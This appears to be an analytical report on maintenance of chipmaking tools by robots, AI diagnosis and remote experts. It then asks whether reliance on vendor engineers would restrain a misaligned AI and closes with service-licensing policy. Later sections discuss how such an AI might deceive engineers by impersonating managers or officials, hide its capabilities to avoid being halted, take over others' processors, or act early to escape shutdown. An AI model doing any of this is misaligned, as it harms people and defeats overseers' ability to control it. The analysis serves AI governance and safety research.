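GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, has used Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, at its Vermont fab for more than four years. In April 2026 two Spots also began patrolling the sub-fab, the area under the production floor that houses pumps and pipes, at its Singapore site. By mid-November they had completed more than 90,000 inspections with a mission success rate of 99 percent, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (2026). That is roughly 200 a day per robot. GlobalFoundries moved 875 routine inspections onto the robots in two weeks and plans to more than double that number, according to International Business Times Australia's *Robot Dog Spot Logs 90,000 Inspections as Boston Dynamics Expands GlobalFoundries Deal*.

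These figures come from the companies themselves and appear to measure how reliably the robots finish their rounds. They don't include faults found, faults missed or false alarms. GlobalFoundries' manufacturing chief, Pradip Singh, says Spot has helped the company adopt predictive maintenance, which means replacing a part when the data suggest it will soon fail. Testing his claim would require comparing downtime with and without the robots, and neither company seems to have published such a comparison.

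Predictive maintenance could be especially useful to a fab that has lost its vendor. Technicians who replace parts on a fixed schedule throw away some that had months of use left. With good predictions, they could replace parts less often and make a limited stock of spares last longer.

### Diagnosis

ASML is working on AI diagnosis with the French company Mistral. Mistral AI's *ASML and Mistral* (2026) lists analyzing machine logs to find the root causes of faults among the first uses. In June, ASML (2026) reported that early pilots had identified certain errors "more than 70% faster while matching engineers' accuracy".

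Even if this is right, the scanner's downtime would fall by less than 70 percent, because diagnosis is only part of it. Suppose a scanner is down for 20 hours, and engineers spend five of those finding the fault. If AI cuts diagnosis time by 70 percent, the downtime falls to 16.5 hours. If "70% faster" means 1.7 times the speed, it falls to about 18 hours.

A bigger limitation is that the pilots compared the AI with engineers on errors the engineers could presumably diagnose already. A cut-off fab would most need help with faults its own engineers can't identify. A better test would give the AI records, with the answers removed, of old faults that local teams had passed to ASML's experts, and count how many it diagnosed correctly. ASML has the records to run this test but doesn't seem to have published one.

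A fab that is cut off might also lose access to the AI. ASML's system draws on error logs and service records, and ASML could withdraw it along with its other support. Lam Research sells a similar service, Equipment Intelligence, which shortens troubleshooting by analysing the data its tools collect on every wafer, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). A fab could instead run a general-purpose AI model on its own logs and manuals. No vendor could withdraw that model, but it would have records of only one company's faults.

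### Remote experts and local hands

Vendors' experts can already guide repairs remotely. A technician in the fab wears a headset with a camera, and the expert sees the same view, talks the technician through the job and marks things in the technician's view. ASML first tried this in its own laboratory in the Netherlands. An engineer wearing a HoloLens 2 headset entered the cleanroom alone while an expert assisted remotely, according to Microsoft, which makes the headset.

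The pandemic then forced ASML to use the method on a real problem. In mid-2020, a team installing an EUV scanner in Taiwan ran into a pressure fault it could not explain. ASML would normally have flown in an expert, but quarantine rules would have delayed him by at least two weeks, so a local engineer put on a headset instead (van Gerven, 2020, *Pandemic accelerates ASML's adoption of AR*). Chipmakers had been reluctant to allow cameras in their fabs because they feared exposing trade secrets. GlobalFoundries was the first to allow them for ASML's service work, according to Electronics360.

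Jared Fredrick, who manages ASML's DUV support centre for North America, says people in the field may have "good hands, but not all the skills" for a particular job. ASML compares the headset to a coach who could turn its wearer into a master chess player but not a football star. The comparison overstates what the headset can do, but it fairly distinguishes knowledge, which an expert can pass on over a video link, from physical skill, which the technician must already have.

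Other companies use the same approach. KLA's service engineers use an augmented-reality system in training and on customer visits to help them find hard-to-locate components. ZEISS now uses remote sessions for standard tasks as well as emergencies. Chipmakers can also use the method with their own staff, as Intel was doing during a repair in Ireland with the HoloLens 2 by April 2021, according to Next Reality (2021). None of these companies seems to have published a comparison of repair times or mistakes with and without a headset.

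Remote guidance lets a vendor support more tools with fewer experts. If an expert spends two days travelling for every day of work on site, working remotely would triple the number of jobs that person could do. It also lets the vendor send less experienced people to the fab. The chipmaker can then replace the vendor's on-site staff more easily, but the experts become harder to replace because they are fewer and farther away. A government could stop the experts from helping without recalling anyone from the fab, and the MATCH Act's definition of servicing already covers remote help.

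The method would also make a ban easier to evade. A former ASML specialist could guide technicians in China over a video link from a third country, and customs officers would have no shipment to stop. The technicians would still need parts, and the specialist would not have ASML's latest data, but the guidance might be enough to fix a familiar fault.

An AI system could eventually take the expert's place. It would have to interpret video and machine logs and give clear instructions, but it would not need a body. This will probably become practical well before a robot can repair a scanner, though a fab would still depend on parts and on people with ordinary mechanical skills. RVO's *AdvAR4AIServ*, a Dutch government record of a research project with ASML, describes a plan to use headset video to recognise what a service engineer does and in what order, but it gives no evidence of a working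 system. Such recordings could help turn unwritten knowledge into procedures for a person or a machine.

### Planning and requalification

People still do much of the planning. ASML describes how Edison Alameda, a second-line EUV support engineer in Arizona, starts his day at seven by reading a report on the problems of the previous 12 hours, then works with first-line engineers to decide what is most urgent and who will do it. AI could probably draft such a plan, since the work is largely reading reports and checking which people and parts are available. Nobody seems to have published a trial measuring how well it would do.

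Toolmakers have built parts of requalification into their machines, such as the automatic laser-beam adjustment in ASML's newer EUV light sources. ASML also says that AI has increased the throughput of its electron-beam inspection tools by improving their images and choosing where to inspect. This could shorten the wait for results from test wafers, but the fab would still have to run the wafers, and engineers would still have to diagnose any bad results.

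### Exchanging parts with Dextro

Lam Research's Dextro is the clearest case of a robot doing physical maintenance on chipmaking tools. Lam launched it in 2024 as a collaborative robot, one designed to work beside people. It installs, secures and cleans consumable parts, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants* (2026). These jobs are repetitive, and small errors matter. If a ring sits slightly off-centre in an etching chamber, the plasma may cut one side of the wafer deeper than the other.

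Lam's Dextro robot covered eight types of tool in the first quarter of 2026, up from six in the previous quarter, according to MarketBeat. Lam has also introduced a version with ten times the computing power. On the company's next earnings call, chief executive Tim Archer said Lam had doubled the number of preventive-maintenance tasks it could automate since the start of the year (transcribed in StatementDog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). Lam first proved the robot in flash-memory production and is now extending it to DRAM. Archer said the rollout was still in its "very early stages".

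He claimed that automated maintenance is more precise and repeatable, so more tools recover properly at the first attempt and spend more time in production. This is plausible, but he gave no error rate or increase in availability, and named no fabs. The doubling is hard to interpret without a starting number, since it could mean from five tasks to ten or from 50 to 100. The best evidence would be a chipmaker's records of similar chambers, some serviced by hand and some by Dextro, showing how long each took to return to production and how long it ran before its next failure. No customer seems to have published such records.

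The tasks that Lam describes also leave out much of a repair. People presumably still do most of the rest, which includes deciding whether the chamber needs work, making it safe, and dealing with unexpected problems such as a seized bolt or a crack.

Dextro doesn't free a chipmaker from its vendor either, because it replaces some of a Lam engineer's labour with a machine that Lam supplies and updates. At an investor event on 2 December 2026, Archer presented predictive and robotic maintenance as services that save customers money and make Lam more profitable, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Sees Advanced Packaging Growth Above 70%*. If Lam left, a fab that already owned a Dextro might keep using it for the tasks it was set up to do, but would have trouble repairing it or adapting it to a new tool. The 2022 American rules should prevent Lam from supplying a Dextro to YMTC's advanced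 fabs.

No company seems to offer an equivalent for EUV scanners. Replacing a droplet generator looks like the best job to automate first, since it is frequent and routine. Brienna Hall's hose repair at Micron would be much harder for a robot, which would have to work by touch in a crowded cabinet without spilling water on the electronics.

### Chipmakers' plans for robots

Samsung is trying to develop its own maintenance robots. It set up a permanent team for fab robots on 1 September 2026, drawing on researchers who had worked on automation and on making equipment and components in Korea. Korea JoongAng Daily, citing industry sources, reports that maintenance is likely to be the first target. The robots would take over work from contractors and on-site engineers. If Samsung succeeds, it would depend less on vendors' labour, whereas a chipmaker that buys Dextro might not.

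The team is still defining the robots' routes, their work areas and how the fab stores parts. It also has to standardise maintenance procedures, because components sit in different places on different tools. Vendors could make this much easier by designing tools with connectors and panels that a robot can handle, but they have little reason to help a customer do without their service.

In early 2026 Samsung announced that it would turn its factories in Korea and abroad into AI-powered autonomous factories by 2030. This is a weaker promise than an unmanned fab, because an autonomous factory may still have many workers. Samsung seems unlikely to have robots repairing its scanners by 2030, since work on automating maintenance is still at an early stage.

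GlobalFoundries will begin testing Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, in early 2027. The companies will look for suitable tasks, assess how to integrate the robot into the fab and start training it. They have not shown that Atlas can maintain a chipmaking tool, and they could easily choose simpler work for it.

Siemens (2026) reports that a wheeled humanoid tested at its electronics factory in Germany moved 60 containers an hour and ran for more than eight hours, with a pick-and-place success rate above 90 percent. If exchanging a part takes 30 separate movements, a robot with a 90 percent success rate on each would complete all 30 without a mistake only about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). To do so 95 percent of the time, it could fail on only about one movement in 600. The real gap may be smaller because a robot that notices a failed grip can try again, although that doesn't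 help if it has already scratched a mirror or stripped a thread.

### Number of robots or dexterity

Robot makers could probably supply enough machines for fab maintenance if the machines were good enough. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The main limit on making more is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current reducer output would support about 500,000 humanoids a year if robot makers bought all of it.

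Fabs would need far fewer robots. On the earlier estimates, the industry's 50,000 or so support staff fill at most 12,500 round-the-clock posts. Even with two robots per post to allow for charging and breakdowns, 25,000 would be enough. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot, which would lower the ceiling on robot production to about 170,000 a year, still almost seven times what fabs would need. Denain and Rivière caution that the reducers in fingers are much smaller than those in other joints, so existing factories may not be able to make enough of them.

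Specialised robots would need even smaller numbers. Lam has more than 40,000 chambers in the field for conductor etching, one of its main product lines. If each needed six hours of robotic work a month, and each robot worked 400 hours a month, Lam would need

$$\frac{40{,}000 \times 6}{400} = 600 \text{ robots.}$$

Robots' dexterity and reliability are much more likely to be the limit than the number built. Denain and Rivière write that most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work, and that most buyers want them for research or marketing. They think that if robots suddenly became capable of most manual work at the end of 2027, producing 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5–10 million plausible. Fabs would need only a small fraction of those, and could outbid most other buyers because an idle scanner is so expensive.

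Better software may make up for some of the shortcomings of robot hands. Denain and Rivière point out that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. But they expect early demand to come from warehouses, logistics and light manufacturing, which don't need full dexterity. Makers of general-purpose robots therefore have little commercial reason to start with the few tens of thousands of jobs in chip-tool maintenance. The first robots that can do more than Dextro may well come from toolmakers and large chipmakers, which know the work and would gain the most from automating it.

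## Whether the dependence would hold back a misaligned AI: theoretical arguments

The argument that field service would hold back a misaligned AI has three premises:

1. An AI that wants more compute needs new chips.
2. New chips need working fabs.
3. Working fabs need vendor engineers.

If all three are true, people could stop the AI's expansion by refusing to work on the tools. ("Wants" means only that the system acts as if it were seeking more compute.) *The Silicon Leash*, an essay on a personal blog, makes the broader claim that a superintelligent AI would depend on the human-run chip industry for at least 10 to 20 years, because only ASML makes EUV scanners, a leading fab takes three to five years to build, and much of the knowledge needed to run one is unwritten.

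### How well the premises hold

An AI would need new chips only once it could get no more use out of existing ones. By the earlier estimate, the world will have about 57 million H100e at the end of 2026. An AI running on 1 percent of them could in principle grow a hundredfold before it needed a fab. It might rent the chips or persuade their owners to assign them to it. It might also use other people's processors without permission, as a research prototype described in Clark's *Import AI 467* has already done.

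New chips need fabs, at least if they resemble today's chips, but perhaps not the most advanced ones. An AI that cared less about cost than a foundry does could use multi-patterning with DUV scanners, or write patterns with an electron beam, which is precise but very slow. These tools also need maintenance, so the AI would still depend on people, but it would have more people to choose from.

The premise about vendor engineers is too strong. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists service engineers, spare parts and continual process adjustment among a fab's requirements, but those engineers need not work for the vendor. YMTC has made flash memory for almost four years without its American vendors. The premise is most convincing for EUV scanners, which nobody is known to have kept running without ASML.

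Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if the engineers knew they were helping the AI and wanted to stop, and if enough of them kept refusing to help.

### Self-sufficient AI

The dependence would end completely if AI systems could do all the work themselves. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, calls this milestone a self-sufficient AI population. She means a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. In January 2026, she thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

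Cotra explains in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI that could repair scanners would not be self-sufficient if people still did all the repairs and it had no robots to take over. She expects the gap between ability and deployment to be short, because AI companies, fabs and toolmakers would race to automate their work. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready.

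In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree sharply about when AI might become self-sufficient. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, sees less than a 10 percent chance of it happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

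Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular problem. Cotra answers that companies would already have trained AI systems on this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable. She adds that AI systems might also become good enough at learning to work it out from textbooks and experiments, though they would do the job badly at first.

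Both answers have weaknesses when applied to field service. The service records that would make the best training data belong to ASML, Lam Research and the other vendors, so an AI without access to them would start at a large disadvantage. Learning by trial and error is also risky on a scanner that the AI cannot replace. But Lee's thought experiment removes everyone at once, and a patient AI could learn from the engineers before they were gone.

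They also disagree about how strong the incentive is to automate fabs. Lee suspects that fabs have already automated most routine tasks and mainly need people with very specific knowledge to fix the machines, sometimes at night. He doubts that replacing those people would make a fab much more profitable, though he says he doesn't know the industry well. Cotra replies that AI companies want more chips than TSMC can supply, so anything that helps the industry build and staff more fabs would be valuable. She is probably right about the incentive, but the trials of fab robots so far support Lee's description of the work that remains to be automated.

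Lee also objects that the robots themselves need repair, and that a humanoid is not economical if it has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out. He expects companies to use cheaper, specialised machines for 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire a person for the rest. Cotra thinks software limits today's robots more than their bodies do.

Lee's point about cost is weaker for field service than for the whole economy, though dexterity remains a harder problem than cost. He concedes that an AI needing only about a thousand humanoid robots could keep repairing or replacing them even if they broke down every week. The earlier estimate of 12,500 round-the-clock service posts is higher, but much closer to a thousand than to the 100 million or more robots he has in mind for replacing human labour generally.

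Cotra also suggests that a superintelligent AI might skip robots and fabs by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks such a technology could take decades to develop. If it arrived sooner, control over chipmaking tools would stop mattering, but nobody has good evidence on how likely that is.

### How many people the AI would still need

AI self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and dependence on people would become a weaker brake before then. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Cotra wants researchers to track how this number falls. Once it reaches thousands or hundreds, she argues, a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for an AI takeover.

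Chip-tool service is already a small part of that total. By the earlier rough estimate, vendors employ about 50,000 support staff, 10,000 of them at ASML. A small workforce makes an organised refusal easier, because one company can order its engineers to stop, but it also leaves the AI fewer people to recruit or replace. An AI that won over every field service engineer would still need the tens of millions of other workers, including miners, power-plant workers and chemical suppliers.

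In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra divides the path to automation into three stages. At "adequacy", machines can just barely keep a sector producing without people. At "parity", losing the machines would slow the sector more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. She applies these stages to AI research and to AI production, which includes fabs and the companies that equip them. She expects AI research to come first, followed by production as AI systems learn physical skills and companies build enough robots.

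Adequacy is the stage that matters most for a total refusal. If the refusal came before the AI reached it, chipmaking would eventually stop. A later refusal would still cut output heavily, but the AI could keep making some chips and use them to improve its repairs. In the half-life model, the fab's output would then stay above some minimum instead of falling toward zero. Observers might not notice that the AI had reached adequacy, because no company would hand a fab over to machines that could barely run it.

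### Would an AI destroy the people it needs?

*A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a post from the research group AI Impacts, uses this dependence to argue against a scenario in which AI kills everyone on Earth at once without warning. ("TAI" stands for transformative AI.) It argues that power plants would soon lack operators and parts, and that the AI's processors would wear out after about five to seven years with nobody left to make new ones. An AI that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would therefore destroy itself too.

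The AI might believe that it could learn to run the supply chain alone, but according to AI Impacts, it could be sure only after testing its skills. People would probably notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. AI Impacts accepts that the AI might instead enslave or persuade the people with the right skills, but thinks this would be hard because there are many of them, spread around the world.

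A commenter replied that the post doesn't look at the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious ways to reduce the difficulties. The commenter thought an AI would need people at first, and that the interesting question is for how long. That is a fair criticism. The post's argument works against an AI that kills everyone immediately, but a capable AI could wait, keep people at work, and automate their jobs one by one. Companies would probably help, since they want to automate those jobs anyway.

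The essay *You are Underestimating The Likelihood*, which is more hopeful about AI keeping people around, suggests watching for data centres that could run without the global supply chain. The frequency of human repairs to data centres, power plants and long-range networks would then indicate how much an AI would risk by harming the economy. Repairs to chipmaking tools could be used the same way, and vendors already record them.

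Keeping people alive is also a low standard. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, asks when an AI that doesn't care about people would leave them at least as well off as they were before AI. In his model, trade can benefit both sides only if

$$1 - \theta > \max(\bar{x}, x_h).$$

Here θ is the share of its productivity that the AI keeps without human help, so 1 − θ measures its dependence. The symbol x̄ stands for the smallest share of all resources that keeps human labour and institutions working, and x_h for the share people need to be as well off as before. If AI made resources in human hands ten times as productive, x_h would be one tenth in the version of the model that Mohseni uses for calculations. If x̄ were also no more than one tenth, such a trade would be possible only if the AI lost more than 10 percent of its output without people.

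Even then, the trade might not happen. An AI with enough bargaining power would give people only what kept them working, or what they could get by refusing to deal with it, whichever was greater. Engineers whom the AI still needed might therefore go on repairing scanners in a world that had become much worse for them. Mohseni's model is abstract, though, and nobody has measured θ for any real system.

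*The Silicon Leash* is more optimistic because it argues that an AI couldn't force experts to share what they know. By its figures, TSMC gets yields of over 90 percent on 3-nanometre chips and Samsung gets about 50 percent, although both use the same ASML machines. If those figures are right, expertise matters a great deal, but Samsung still made chips without TSMC's. An AI stuck at Samsung's yield would get a little over half as many good chips per wafer as TSMC. With compute doubling every nine months, that loss equals about eight months of growth. The essay's argument also applies only to force, and engineers who are well paid, or who don't know that they are helping an AI, would share their expertise willingly.

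An AI could get around a refusal by making better use of its existing chips, finding people to do the work, using robots, or relying on a state or company that wanted the same expansion.

### Better software

An AI that cannot get more chips can still run more copies of itself on the chips it has. Cotra suggests that it could train smaller models to imitate it (distillation) or make its code more efficient. Halving the compute that each copy needs would double the number of copies. That is almost as much as the AI would gain from all the chips made after a cut-off, which would raise the stock by a factor of about 2.2 in the half-life model with chip output halving every 12 months.

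AI systems can already find some improvements of this kind. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462* that the start-up Recursive used an automated research system to set records for training small language models quickly and for optimising low-level programs that run on AI chips. These are the company's own results, on problems where a computer can score each attempt quickly. They don't show how much more efficient a frontier model could become.

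Cotra expects improvements from software alone to run out eventually, after which the AI would need more hardware. But she also expects AI systems to train much more capable successors on the chips they already have. Dependence on vendor field service could therefore hold the number of chips steady while the AI running on them improved a great deal.

### People who do the work anyway

An AI doesn't need engineers to support its goals. Most already repair scanners for a salary without asking who will use the chips, and they would presumably continue if a customer's orders happened to serve an AI's plans. Persuasion matters only if ASML has stopped service and the AI needs individual engineers to defy that decision.

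The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026). Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other institutions ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

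In the first experiment, AI raised agreement by about 13 points compared with the control group. Elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, raised it by 8 points. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. When limited to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a real £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence. The June version of the study, which Clark summarised, gave a difference of 10.8 pence, so the size of the AI's advantage is less certain than its direction.

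When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the opinion experiments again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new gift after about four and a half months.

This is very different from persuading an ASML engineer to defy a service ban. The participants had volunteered for online surveys, were talking to strangers, and risked at most a pound. The engineer could lose her career or go to prison, and would have to keep returning to the fab in person. She could also consult colleagues, and ASML would probably warn her that someone might try to recruit her. The fading effects also matter, because the machines need maintenance for years. But an AI could talk to her every day, which the study didn't test.

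More worryingly, participants were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of its claims were false. An AI might therefore have more success deceiving an engineer than changing her loyalties. It could pose as a customer, an ASML manager or a government official with an exemption.

The averages may also understate the risk, because an AI could look for the few people most willing to help. Looking after ten scanners takes about 20 people, or 0.2 percent of ASML's support workforce. The signing bonuses for China's EUV team suggest that money can recruit that many people without unusual powers of persuasion. But 20 defectors would lack ASML's parts supply, so they could probably delay a fab's decline more easily than prevent it.

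### What the engineers would have to know

Even field service engineers determined not to help a misaligned AI would struggle to tell when they were doing so. They see a scanner's alarms, sensor readings and worn parts, but the scanner may print chips for phones, cars and data centres in the same week. The foundry knows which company designed each chip, the designer knows who bought it, and the cloud company that owns it knows which account is using it. The AI might be using that account under an ordinary company's name.

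A chip can take up to six months to make, which makes it harder for engineers to withhold service from a misaligned AI. An engineer who fixes a scanner in January may help produce a processor that an AI first uses in the summer, and nobody could have known in January whether that AI would be misaligned.

The warning would therefore have to come from outside the fab, probably from an AI company or a government that had discovered what the system was doing. ASML would want strong evidence before acting on it, since refusing service would also hurt the foundry's other customers.

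A capable AI would have reason to prevent that evidence from appearing. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and such systems were not too common, every highly capable AI would hide its ability as long as doing so cost it less than

$$(1 - \eta)V.$$

V is the value to the AI of being allowed to continue, and η is the chance that evaluators detect the concealment. If η were 90 percent, hiding would still benefit the AI as long as it reduced its payoff by less than a tenth of V. Concealment would not by itself prove bad intentions, because even an aligned AI might hide its ability in order to avoid being halted. Mohseni concludes that the decision to halt an AI should not depend on its capability alone.

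### Robots

Robots that could do the repairs would make the engineers' knowledge and loyalty irrelevant, but they are probably further off than the other ways around the engineers' refusal, since nobody has yet shown a machine doing a complete repair. An AI would also need to obtain the robots, get them into a fab and keep them working. Unless the AI already controlled the fab, the fab's owner would have to agree, and a plan to replace every service engineer would be hard to hide. But a chipmaker might welcome the plan as a way to save money.

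### A state or company that wants the expansion

A misaligned AI may never need to evade anyone if its owner also wants more compute. AI companies are already buying chips as fast as fabs can make them. If a company wrongly believed its AI was safe, ASML's engineers would keep the fabs running under ordinary contracts, and the AI would get new chips by being useful.

Dependence also gives leverage only to those who control something the AI cannot get elsewhere. In Mohseni's model, an AI that can buy what it needs from several identical groups has to pay each group only what it would get by refusing to deal. On this view, individual engineers have little leverage, because another engineer can usually take over the job. ASML has much more, as does any government that can give it orders.

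Those who control field service may have different interests from everyone else. A government that feared falling behind a rival might order ASML to keep servicing the fabs that supplied its own AI companies, even after warnings about a particular system. In one of Mohseni's calculations, a small group that controls what the AI needs stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is nearly independent. The rest of the population loses that protection much earlier, unless the AI cares about them.

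A state could also build its own service organisation, as China is doing, and keep maintaining its tools after ASML had stopped. Governments could try to bind such states by treaty, but the treaty would have to cover everyone able to maintain the relevant tools.

### Slower growth and existing harm

A misaligned AI could do harm with the chips it already has, which a service cut-off would leave running. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that a huge population of AI systems without bodies could be dangerous through the internet alone. It compares them to a large and growing number of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation online. The comparison assumes far more capable systems than existed at the time, but none of the harm it describes requires a new chip.

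How much the brake could help depends on the outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose any realistic way to regain control of their future. It also separates these from severe but recoverable disasters, and argues that each step from an initial failure to a permanent loss needs its own evidence.

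The dependence on vendor field service is most relevant to deliberate extinction. An AI that wanted to outlive humanity would first have to become self-sufficient, which would take longer if it couldn't expand its hardware. Disempowering humanity would require much less self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks an AI could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for important physical work, and field service engineers might be among the people it kept employed. An AI could also do severe damage with a cyberattack or an engineered disease without any growth in its compute.

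Slower growth could still reduce these dangers by limiting how many copies an AI can run and how large a successor it can train. It would also give people more time to detect a misaligned system and improve their defences. Mohseni sees time as the main benefit of human leverage, and wants people to use that time to develop ways to verify an AI's alignment and hold it to its commitments.

But a longer wait for self-sufficiency could also make an AI act sooner. An AI that expected to become self-sufficient within two years might cooperate until then. If a service cut-off extended the wait to ten years, the AI would face a much greater risk that people would discover its aims, shut it down or build a rival. It might then act with the compute it already had, even at some risk to its own survival.

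## How governments could use servicing as a brake: policy proposals

Published plans for restraining AI mostly aim to control who gets chipmaking tools and what fabs make with them. Few deal with the people who keep the tools running. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements but has no category for servicing. Two of the proposals would restrict exports of fab equipment and cap chip production, and three would send inspectors into fabs.

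### What the proposals cover

The idea of slowing computing through chip factories is older than today's AI industry. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay from around 2012, the writer Gwern considered how a government could hold back the growth in computing power. The purpose was almost the reverse of current plans, since Gwern was looking for a way to delay brain emulation, the simulation of a whole human brain on a computer, so that AI written from scratch would arrive first. Emulation needs enormous computing power, so slower progress in chips would probably delay it more than it would delay AI.

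Gwern targeted fabs because fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing, and their plants were too large and expensive to hide or to rebuild quickly. The argument doesn't involve vendor engineers. Its evidence comes from accidents, such as a voltage dip of about 0.07 seconds that stopped a Toshiba flash-memory fab in December 2010. The fab was fully running again after two days but lost 20 percent of its output for the quarter. Two days are only about 2 percent of a quarter, so most of the loss presumably came from wafers ruined by the interruption. A service cut-off would do much less damage, because the fab could finish the wafers it had started.

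In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) outline a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. They argue that rivals could easily verify a moratorium because they would only have to check that cutting-edge production had stopped. They see no technical obstacle to spotting new fabs or confirming that a fab has shut down, but think that controlling equipment or inspecting a working fab would take significant effort. Their list of measures covers equipment, materials and fabs, but not servicing.

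They add that one state might impose the moratorium alone as a last resort, but they don't explain how that state would stop fabs in other countries. Withdrawing vendor service is one of the few ways to do that without force, so servicing may matter more to a unilateral moratorium than to an agreed one.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a servicing proposal. It calls for an international body to keep a register of critical tools and parts, including EUV scanners, Zeiss optics, Cymer lasers, and quartz and silicon carbide components for process chambers. The register is meant to prevent secret chip production, but some of these components wear out, so controlling them would also affect maintenance. The paper also suggests that governments could put pressure on violators by "denying upstream support from vendors".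 It doesn't define that support, but elsewhere it gives chip-design software and firmware updates as examples of what a violator could lose, so it may not mean field engineers.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other, but every transfer of equipment for making AI chips would need consensus on the treaty's Executive Council. The rule is stricter for equipment because a country could join, build up its fabs, and then leave. An AI chip is useful for a few years, while a fab can make new ones for much longer. The treaty's article on chip production covers sales and transfers of tools but not their maintenance. This is a notable gap, because a country that left would still need someone to service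 its tools.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) recommends exporting chipmaking tools only to places likely to accept future inspections. This would keep the supply chain concentrated, and Barnett thinks its spread would be hard to reverse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats access to tools as the most upstream point of control and warns that export controls would lose leverage if more companies made advanced chips.

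Barnett doesn't discuss servicing, and his advice to act early applies poorly to it. Refusing to sell a tool keeps it out of a rival's hands, but a rival that already owns the tool and is refused service has a reason to learn to do the work itself. A government that wants to preserve its control over servicing for an emergency should usually let servicing continue until then.

The three designs below are analysis. They combine existing export-control powers with pieces of these proposals.

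### A licence for each service visit

Under this design, the vendor's home government would approve work on tools in foreign fabs. The Dutch government would license ASML, the Japanese government Tokyo Electron, and the American government Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. All three governments already license exports of tools and parts, and would extend that system to servicing.

Visits are awkward to license individually, however, because vendor engineers work in large fabs every day. If each of the 314 EUV scanners in operation needed one visit a week, ASML would have to file about 16,000 applications a year for those machines alone. Officials would probably approve routine work for a few months at a time and require separate licences for major replacement parts, software updates and help from second-line experts.

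These permits could lapse unless officials renewed them. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a similar system for AI chips, called offline licensing, in which a chip performs a fixed amount of computation and then stops until an authority extends its licence. Permits that expire are politically easier to end, because a government can let them run out rather than make a visible and probably unpopular decision to revoke them.

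A government could suspend servicing for almost any reason the law allowed, such as a smuggled scanner, a failed safety test at an AI company or a trade dispute. Officials would find this flexibility convenient, but a fab would not know what it had to do to keep its service. Officials could check that the vendor had stayed away by comparing its work orders with its parts shipments and the fab's entry records, but they could not tell from these whether somebody else had done the repair.

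A refusal would take effect the same day, but an EUV fab's output would probably fall over weeks or months, and a DUV fab's output would fall more slowly. A short refusal could be reversed quickly, since local engineers could return within days of a new licence. After a long refusal, they would also have to repair and requalify the tools.

Licensing would let a handful of Dutch officials decide which of the world's leading chipmakers slowly declined, and they would rely on ASML to tell them which jobs were urgent. ASML should not make these decisions itself, because it sells to competing chipmakers and has its own interest in which of them succeed. Requiring written reasons and the consent of several governments would reduce the risk of abuse but slow the response to an emergency.

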